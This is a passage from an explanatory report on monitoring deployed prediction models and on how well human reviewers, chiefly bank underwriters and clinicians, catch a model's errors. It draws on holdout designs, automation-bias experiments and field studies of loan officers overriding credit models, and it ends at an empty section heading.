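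The test can also harm borrowers. If the model is right, about 100 of the 400 will default, leaving them with damaged credit records and debts they cannot pay. A cheaper version samples only applicants just above the cut-off. At an average default probability of 17%, the bank loses an average of €350 per loan and fewer borrowers are harmed, but it learns nothing about people whom the model wrongly places far above the cut-off. Both versions take two years to produce results, so a holdout is better suited to detecting slow errors against a group than a sudden change in the economy.

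Many firms instead use a challenger model, which scores the same applicants as the working model without affecting any decision. This is safe, and a sudden rise in disagreement between the models is a useful alert. But the bank still has outcomes only for loans the working model approved, so if the challenger would have accepted someone the working model refused, the bank can't tell which was right. To find out, it has to let the challenger decide a share of the cases, as Solozobov reports that some firms do, and for those applicants it is running a holdout. Approving the applicants a good challenger picks should cost less than approving applicants at random, but the bank still gets no outcomes for anyone both models refuse.

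### Actions that hide a failure

Acting on an alert can also change the outcome that would have shown whether the alert was right. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), by Jean Feng and colleagues, describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. Clinicians who trust the model follow up the patients with high scores, and some of those patients stay well as a result.

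Suppose the model accurately gives 100 patients a 30% risk of readmission without follow-up, and follow-up prevents a third of readmissions. Twenty patients return instead of 30, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by ten percentage points, and ten of its correct warnings look like false alarms. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the model would rate similar patients as lower risk, and the hospital might stop following them up.

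The opposite error, missing a real failure, is more dangerous. If the patients have become sicker and their true risk is now 45%, but follow-up still prevents a third of readmissions, 30 of the 100 return. The observed rate matches the prediction, so a calibration check detects no error even though the model underestimates the risk by 15 percentage points. A bank has the same problem when it blocks a suspicious payment, because no dispute follows and the bank can confirm the fraud only by asking the cardholder.

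Looking only at untreated patients doesn't solve this, because clinicians choose whom to treat. One remedy is to reweight the untreated patients. If clinicians follow up 80% of flagged patients who live alone and 50% of the others, each untreated patient who lives alone counts five times and each other untreated patient counts twice, which restores the original mix. This works only if the records contain every reason for treatment that is related to risk. If nurses also call patients who sounded unwell on the telephone but don't record that reason, the reweighted group is still healthier than the full group of flagged patients, and the model again appears to overestimate risk.

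Feng and colleagues therefore treat the choice of data as part of the monitor's design. Records of ordinary care are plentiful, but using them requires strong assumptions of this kind. An experiment that randomly assigns follow-up requires far fewer. Few hospitals would withhold a useful telephone call from patients at high risk, so an experiment is easiest to justify for patients near the threshold, where clinicians are unsure whether the call helps. Ordinary records may also contain hardly any untreated patients with the highest scores to reweight, because clinicians almost always treat them.

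## Laboratory experiments on whether reviewers notice a wrong model

Records of real decisions seldom show how many of a model's mistakes the reviewers caught, because nobody knows the right answer for every case. In an experiment, researchers can choose cases with known answers, plant wrong advice and count how often people follow it. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where surgery or a panel of experts can settle the diagnosis, but one large study tested the sort of staff who review loans.

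### Bank and recruitment staff with a biased AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes and received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30. The loan grew to 300 points, and the applicant then chose how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant performed, including those nobody later chose, so selective labels were not a problem.

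The professionals picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire or to lend to. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and a score from a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, a clearer warning than most underwriters get about a score.

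The professionals followed both AIs to the same small extent. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Afterwards they rated the two AIs as equally fair. Those who said they relied on the AI had not followed it noticeably more than the others, so a bank may learn very little by asking its underwriters how much they rely on a score.

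Even this weak influence changed the overall pattern of choices. Professionals without an AI slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. With the generic AI, choices moved towards men, which the conference paper describes as discrimination against women. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), also states in its summary that the generic AI introduced a bias against women. However, its detailed results show this bias mainly among male professionals, and for the whole group the report describes a fall in discrimination against men.

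The results for nationality are clearer. The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger among the Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding without AI. The fair AI did not take nationality into account, but it did not remove the German professionals' bias against Italians.

The professionals also gave up money by ignoring the advice. Bankers with the generic AI chose borrowers who repaid 109.8 points on average, and would have received 119.8 by following every recommendation. With the fair AI, the figures were 107.2 and 114.9. Bankers without an AI received 109.1, no better than choosing at random. These gaps probably overstate the AIs' advantage, because the researchers trained the AIs on the same 528 people the professionals were judging.

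Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals went against even the AI's strongest recommendations about 45% of the time and still absorbed part of the bias, and both hurt their decisions. They were also badly placed to do better, because they saw only the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used and could not check payslips or telephone anyone. The experiment ran in the summer of 2023, when 32% of the German bankers had never used decision-support software at work, so staff who now use AI every day might follow it more.

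Thirteen of the professionals gave hour-long interviews afterwards. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They trusted AI most to analyse data, less to guide a decision, and least to judge personal qualities. They thought they were better than an AI at judging individual cases, but the bankers' results do not support this. They asked for guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent 1,411 people, but their loyalty to the employer is a reason to doubt that a reviewer will resist a bias that suits the firm.

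### Doctors given wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

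The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced readers 25% and very experienced readers 46%. The difference between the two conditions includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

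A crossover experiment, in which the same people work both with and without the AI, can measure that harm more directly. Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital had 40 clinicians diagnose 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI's advice and once without, two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The gain was largest among clinicians without training in sports medicine, who went from 79.0% to 95.5%. They also read each scan in about nine seconds instead of sixteen, possibly in part because they checked less.

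With the AI, the 40 clinicians still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had been right alone and the AI was wrong. The researchers attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias. The percentage is high partly because the AI had eliminated 833 other mistakes, which made the total smaller.

A more useful figure is how often clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one when the AI was wrong. They did so in 132 of about 560 readings (24%) in which they had been right without the AI. Even this probably overstates the AI's influence. In a smaller group of readings, both the AI and the clinician alone had been wrong, yet more than a third of those clinicians reached the correct diagnosis in the AI round. People evidently change their minds about difficult scans from one reading to the next, so some of the 132 mistakes would have happened anyway.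 The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them.

Reviewers deferred to a wrong AI even less often in a trial with eight pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). In 12 of those 120, or 10%, the pathologist gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, compared with 18% in the knee experiment. The trial had few AI errors and only eight readers, so the difference could easily come from the kind of image rather than the quality of the review.

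*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below their unaided level. Screen layout can also encourage people to accept a model's advice. In a study of knee osteoarthritis grading, the software had already filled in the AI's grade, so accepting it took the least effort. RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* reports automation bias in about a third of the inaccurate gradings that followed a wrong suggestion.

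Language models present their advice with fluent reasoning, which could make it harder to resist. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for the quality of their reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received the unaltered advice, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The advice on the other three cases was the same for everyone, so the loss on the altered cases was probably about 28 points. The physicians were already free to ignore the advice, so a rule allowing reviewers to disregard a model would not have prevented the loss.

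### Explanations

An explanation might let a reviewer see that a model's prediction rests on the wrong data or faulty reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw the AI's predictions with an explanation and 231 saw the predictions alone. All judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions, for example towards pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

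AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI and 61.7% of the time when shown biased predictions. Adding explanations, which were pictures highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had used, raised accuracy only to 63.9%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians who saw the model relying on the wrong area had to realise that this was a reason to distrust it.

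Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tested explanations on consumers rather than reviewers. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine being each of five credit applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each. Two decisions were correct. In a third, the algorithm refused an applicant because its data wrongly included a debt collection account, as the applicant's profile showed. In another, it relied on a single debt collection record and ignored an income of £180,000. In the last, it never considered an income of £280,000.

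The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The table shows the share who correctly challenged each wrong decision and the share who felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

| Explanation | Wrong input data | One fact given too much weight | Relevant fact ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data available, with averages and sources | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
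| Facts the algorithm used, and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Facts used, importance, averages and sources | 94% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 92% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Listing all the available data made the input error slightly harder to spot, by about two points, but made flawed logic much easier to challenge. Participants who saw every fact about the applicant could notice that the algorithm had overlooked a large income, which was hard to tell from only the facts it had used. Participants did worse when the exact rule was added, and Belton and colleagues suggest that it led them to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense. Overall, participants did worse at the task with the explanations they found more reassuring.

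An underwriter knows more about credit than these participants, so the percentages would differ in a bank. All three wrong decisions were refusals, and someone imagining themselves as the refused applicant has a reason to object. The experiment did not test whether an underwriter would notice the model about to approve a bad loan. It also had no group without an explanation, so it can compare the explanations with each other but not with having none.

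*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on human reviewers to language models that check computer code, summarises earlier experiments in which explanations could increase over-reliance but reduced it when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In the credit experiment, participants could check the debt collection account against the applicant's profile, but had to judge for themselves whether the income mattered. An underwriter could make a check like the first one on a screen that shows the income the model used beside the payslip, which would also reveal an income in cents.

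Citations are a kind of explanation that a reviewer can in principle check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested citations with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their original answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

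The researchers did not plant the model's errors, and the physicians' resistance to them depended heavily on the model's sources. In 48 cases the physician began with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. When none of the model's sources seemed to support its answer, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When a source did seem to support it, they kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 (35%). These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. Physicians whom the answer had already persuaded may have judged its sources more kindly. But the difference is large, and it is a warning for banks that plan to give underwriters a language model's summary with links to the loan file, because a link to a real payslip can make a wrong conclusion about it look verified.

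### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken as a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People liked them less, though, so a bank that chose its review screens by staff satisfaction would probably reject them.

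Deciding first may also make people reject good advice. Fogliato and colleagues reported in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. If the bank's model is right on 95% of files, a general reluctance to change one's mind causes more errors than it prevents, so the bank loses unless the prevented errors are much more expensive.

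In the first experiment of *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), radiologists looking for prostate cancer gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. They did better than without the AI but worse than the AI alone, because they did not follow it often enough. In a later experiment, radiologists saw the AI's prediction at the start and followed it more. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a trial of language models in diagnosis in which performance improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The order may therefore matter less for average accuracy than for how people respond to errors.

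The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered before seeing the model's answer, and still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which the model was wrong. Deciding first therefore doesn't always stop reviewers from switching to a wrong model's answer. The study had no group that saw the model's answer immediately, so it can't show how many more right answers the physicians would have given up if they hadn't decided first.

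An underwriter's first decision is useful to a bank even if it doesn't improve the final one, because it records what the underwriter thought before the model influenced them. The bank can then see how often underwriters change their minds, in which direction, and, for the loans it grants, which opinion was right. But the two-cut-off system makes an independent first decision difficult, because an underwriter who receives a file knows that the model scored it between 6% and 15%, even if the screen hides the exact number. To conceal that, the bank would have to mix in files from outside the middle band.

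### Training, feedback and warnings about single cases

The evidence for training is weaker. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. The clinicians in the knee experiment had seen examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses, and the researchers had told them not to rely on the AI completely, especially when its confidence was low. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models after such training, but that is evidence about using good advice rather than resisting bad advice.

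Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for feedback, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Radiologists in the prostate cancer study received a version of this feedback, which showed how they and the AI had performed on earlier scans, but it did not significantly improve their results with the AI. Loan underwriters would find it even harder to learn from such feedback, since loans take years to repay.

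Warnings about individual cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. The ratings came from three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9.

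The trial presented the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects. The traffic light probably matters more, because the accuracy figure is the same for good and bad advice.

A more drastic approach hides the advice when it is likely to mislead. In the knee experiment, clinicians did worse with the AI than alone when it put the probability of a tear between about 5% and 53%. The researchers estimated that withholding the advice most likely to mislead would cut harmful changes of diagnosis by 41.7%. They substituted the clinicians' own unaided diagnoses, assuming these would stay the same if the advice were hidden. Vanderbilt University's *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) describes a similar approach for models that are less accurate for some groups of patients.

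By the same logic, a bank would hide the score from its underwriters, who see only the doubtful files. This would not catch the model's confident errors, because underwriters never see those files.

### Planted test cases

Airport security tests screeners during live work by planting threats. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener after they respond that it was a test. Real bombs are too rare for ordinary work to show how many a screener misses. The tests give supervisors a detection rate for each screener and give screeners immediate feedback.

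Planted cases may also make people better at finding real ones, but this is less certain because experiments with mammograms and other image searches have had mixed results. Those experiments also tested how people search for rare objects, which is a different task from resisting a model's wrong answer.

The method would suit a bank well as a way to measure how often underwriters catch wrong scores. With 100 loan files that carry a wrong score, the bank could measure a catch rate of about 70% to within nine percentage points. A single underwriter given one test file a day would need about five months to review them all, so the bank would get a useful figure for a team much sooner than for one person. Someone would have to intercept every test file before the decision reached a customer.

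Underwriters may also learn to recognise the tests. A fictitious applicant with no earlier contact with the bank would stand out, so the measured catch rate would be too high. Old loans with known outcomes make more convincing tests and also show how often underwriters overturn correct scores. But the bank has outcomes only for people it once accepted, so it can't use them to test how underwriters treat the kind of applicant it has always refused.

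### Whether people and AI do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments that each compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved on the better of the two when that was the people, and made results worse when it was the AI. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, and tended to do better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no reliable difference.

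A bank normally adopts a scoring model because it predicts default better than its staff do, so loan review is among the tasks where a human reviewer tends to lower average accuracy. The Joint Research Centre's bankers fit this pattern. But a bank also wants reviewers to catch a failing model, and most of the experiments used an AI that was working as its developers intended. If a data feed starts delivering incomes in cents, the model becomes much less accurate than the underwriter, and a reviewer who slightly lowered accuracy all year could then prevent a large loss.

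Later trials with language models had similar results. *AI Consilium* describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone, and another in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care but took longer. In the 2026 trial that compared first and second opinions, physicians with the AI did better than those with conventional resources but not reliably better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also cites a synthesis of studies in which clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians alone on average, but results varied widely between studies and the risk of publication bias was substantial. As models improve, the AI will outperform the human in more of these comparisons, and reviewers will find it harder to improve its ordinary decisions.

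### How laboratory conditions affect the results

Errors planted in these experiments are much more common than most real ones. After the first ten mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong. The ChatGPT trials included errors in half of the cases, and three of the five credit decisions were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists were given 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false finding from the AI.

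A reviewer and a model look less accurate as a team when the model's error rate is high. The very experienced radiologists were right on 82% of mammograms with correct suggestions and 46% with wrong ones. At those rates, they would be right on 71% of all mammograms if 30% of suggestions were wrong, and on 81% if 3% were wrong.

The same high error rates probably make people look better at catching each error, because reviewers who keep seeing mistakes become suspicious. A reviewer who sees one error in a hundred files has little reason to expect another. The lung pathologists are a partial counterexample, since their AI was seldom wrong and they seldom followed its errors. However, *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that a very accurate model can make people more likely to accept its mistakes. No experiment here varied the error rate on the same cases, so the question remains open.

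Low stakes can make people perform worse in an experiment than they do at work. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned an average of €4.40, and some may not have tried very hard. However, underwriters who wrongly override a score at work have to explain why, but they can blame the model if they follow a wrong score. Laboratory participants don't face this pressure to agree with the model, which makes them look more independent than real reviewers.

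Short sessions and the knowledge of being tested both make reviewers look better than they would at work. The physicians in Pakistan worked for 75 minutes, and the professionals in Italy and Germany made 12 choices. Neither group had time to get bored, or to build up trust in a model that had been right nearly every time for a year. Participants in a study also know that somebody will mark their answers, even if they don't know that some of the advice is wrong. Reviewers who work with a model for longer have one advantage, which is that they can learn where it is weak, but only if they find out how their cases ended.

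Laboratory cases also remove many of the means of checking, which makes reviewers look worse at catching errors. A doctor reading a written case can't examine the patient, and an underwriter choosing between two rows of facts can't ask for another bank statement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found less sign of deference than laboratory results would suggest. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors had apparently not copied the chatbot's assessments. But the trial did not plant errors, so it can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

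## Bank staff who can overrule a model: field experiments and loan records

Outside the laboratory, underwriters can make their own enquiries, but they also have sales targets, long queues and sometimes a personal tie to the borrower. Several studies of real lenders and banks measure how well people decide under these conditions. Most are experiments, and one uses a year of loan records.

### People who know no more than the model

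The largest experiment compared people and a machine working separately, so nobody could overrule the model. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied an American car lender that assigned each loan application at random to a machine or a human underwriter. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. According to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021, about two million applications led to some 140,000 loans. Profit averaged 26.4% of the amount lent when people underwrote the loans, and 2.7 percentage points more when the machine did.

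The machine and the human underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The machine's lead grew on complex loans, meaning those where default was hardest to predict. Banks tend to refer such loans to a person. The machine was simple. Jansen and colleagues explain in an appendix that it was a regression equation, while the underwriters followed a guideline that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. Some of the machine's advantage probably came from using exact figures where the guideline used broad bands. An underwriter who can see a model's score isn't limited to those bands.

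The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much a lender would lose by returning to manual decisions after someone uses a kill switch. This lender would have given up about 9% of the machine's profit by sending every application to its underwriters. A model that reads cents as euros could cost far more. But this lender's underwriters were still deciding loans every day, and a lender that had dismissed its underwriters would lose more than 9%.

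Giving people the final say over a model does not by itself lead to better decisions than the model's. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 bankers at a large German savings bank to recommend for or against investing in personal loans. Each banker assessed ten of 24 past loans with known outcomes, saw the AI's risk rating for each, and then made a final recommendation. Bankers could earn €10 for a correct answer. They saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, which had been right about 73% of the time in an earlier test.

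The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's. That difference could be due to chance, since with so few bankers the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. When two yes-or-no recommendations differ, one of them must be right. If we ignore the uncertainty in the 3-point difference, the bankers were therefore right in about 13 or 14 of the 30 disagreements in every 100 recommendations, or about 45%. The Joint Research Centre's bankers, who also saw only the facts that their AI used, would likewise have done better by following it.

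Customers trusted the advice more when a banker was involved. Yang and colleagues passed it on to 130 customers, who had €100 to invest in each of ten loans. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers had given identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time if they knew a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% of the time if it came from the AI alone. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to emotional trust, since they found no evidence that customers thought the advice was better. Customers gained by following the advice in this experiment, but if the AI had been faulty and the bankers had missed it, the same trust would have increased their losses.

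### Information that the model lacks

People improve on a model more reliably when they know something it doesn't. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this in *Machine + Man* with 428 trade creditors, companies that supply goods and let their business customers pay later. The creditors subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether each customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the creditors a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit and told them to use it if they had private information about the customer. The other creditors could still depart from the recommendation as far as their employers allowed, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

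Creditors with the slider increased their deviation from the model's limits by 18% more than the other group did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payment among their customers fell by 13% more. Their customers' scores from an outside credit bureau also rose by two to three points more, on a scale of 100.

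The improvement came mostly from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private companies on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter, the slider made little or no detectable difference to payment. Costello and colleagues infer that models can now capture much of what lenders used to learn through relationships, except when there is almost no public information about the borrower.

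Creditors who later moved far from the model's limit for a customer were also about three times as likely to have written a comment about that customer. One comment in Credit2B's records was "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." A supplier can hear such news well before the customer misses a payment.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Two months is long enough to see who pays late but not who eventually fails. Credit2B did not save the slider's positions, so the researchers had to infer the adjustments from the amounts lent. Costello also served on the company's advisory board.

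*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province. Loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought people back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much it could charge high-risk borrowers. The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender randomly assigns each application to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

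The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, 60.9% of which the AI had recommended refusing. For each loan, they subtracted the estimated profit under the AI's recommendation from the actual profit. The officers' average gain was 0.209% of the amount lent, with a standard deviation of 6.164 percentage points, about 30 times the average. The gain was negative on about 43% of the loans.

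Officers gained more when they used soft information, knowledge that is hard to put into a database. Chen and colleagues identified it from the officers' notes. One note explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of building work on a family homestead, since finished. The average gain was 0.44 percentage points higher on loans where a note explained a lawsuit or an unusual movement of cash, and 0.46 points higher where the officer noted that relatives would support the borrower.

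These notes don't prove that the information caused the gain, because an officer who has already decided to lend more has a reason to write a fuller justification. But the result is consistent with the slider experiment, where random assignment makes that explanation less of a concern.

### Recommendations with inconsistent reasons

A person can also catch some errors by noticing that a model's reasons don't fit together. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators reviewed loan applications with an algorithm's help. They had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the improvement varied across the four conditions.

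Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when their own way of judging differed from its method, but this did not improve their decisions. They disagreed at the right times when the algorithm's recommendation conflicted with the reasons given for it. For example, a recommendation to refuse a loan might list the applicant's long record of punctual repayment as a main reason.

Lu explained the findings in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gain came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. Evaluators who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often they disagreed, but they got better at choosing which cases to overrule. They wrongly refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones. To repeat this measurement, a bank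 would need outcomes for people it would normally refuse, for example from a random holdout.

These results are more encouraging than the laboratory experiment with highlighted X-rays, perhaps because a loan evaluator could compare one stated reason with another.

However, looking for contradictions does not catch consistent errors. If incomes arrive in cents and the model reads them as euros, it will approve applicants because of their high incomes, and the stated reason will fit the recommendation. An evaluator needs other facts to notice the error, such as the applicant's occupation, since a school cleaner is unlikely to earn €300,000 a month.

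Two of the same researchers, Lu and Zhang (2025), ran an experiment at a large Asian microloan company, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?*. Evaluators' decisions improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment on consumers also found a benefit from seeing more data.

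### Favours, targets and fatigue

The Chinese lender's officers also had reasons to make worse decisions. For each loan feature, the table shows the difference between the officers' average gain over the AI on loans with that feature and on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent. It covers all of 2024 and each half separately, because the lender changed how it assessed officers on 1 July.

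| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Whole year | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long note | 25.3% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Note on business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Note on family support | 12.7% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Note explaining a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34.3% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
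| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer staff in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 17.6% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
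| Approval around a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

Chen and colleagues interpret the loss on borrowers from an officer's home province as favouritism. Remote areas matter because officers are supposed to visit the staff who prepare applications to check that they don't misrepresent borrowers, and distant offices are harder to check. The lender put pressure on officers by showing everyone's progress on a large screen in a meeting room. Officers who had approved fewer loans than usual for the time of day then made less profitable decisions.

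Until July 2024, the lender had no formal policy for assessing officers and did not explicitly count the quality of their loans. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months. After this change, favouritism and poor supervision of remote staff did much less harm, and notes about family support were associated with larger gains. But officers who had fallen behind their colleagues lost even more than before, perhaps because half of the assessment still rewarded volume. The busiest hours had made no difference in the first half of the year, but now they did. The researchers suggest that careful decisions are more tiring and that officers relied less on the AI once the quality of their loans affected their pay.

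The new policy may not have caused all of these changes. The lender separated its loan department from the sales department at about the same time, and no comparison group of officers worked under the old rules. Together, the features in the table, the month, the borrower's industry and the officer explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' gains. A manager could use these factors to decide where to look for bad overrides, but not to judge a particular one.

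The car lender's underwriters also responded to incentives in a similar way. The lender limited high-risk borrowers' access to loans of more than 125% of a car's value, and charged more for those loans. Lenders bid for each loan in an auction, so underwriters who wanted to win had a reason to choose risky borrowers just below 125%, where they could still make a low-priced offer. After 36 months, the default rate just below the limit was 8 percentage points (38%) lower on the machine's loans than on the human underwriters' loans. Any bank that sets a sharp cut-off for its staff should check for a cluster of cases just inside it.

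Some overrides that look costly may be deliberate. In the slider experiment, creditors with more discretion had worse payment from customers that several suppliers were competing for, but their total sales orders rose more than the other group's. Costello and colleagues suggest that these creditors accepted more risk to win business, although the order data don't show which customers placed the orders. The model predicted only late payment, so a supplier that cares about sales could reasonably overrule it. A bank needs to know what its staff were trying to achieve before it counts such decisions as mistakes.

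### How the size of a loan affects the gain

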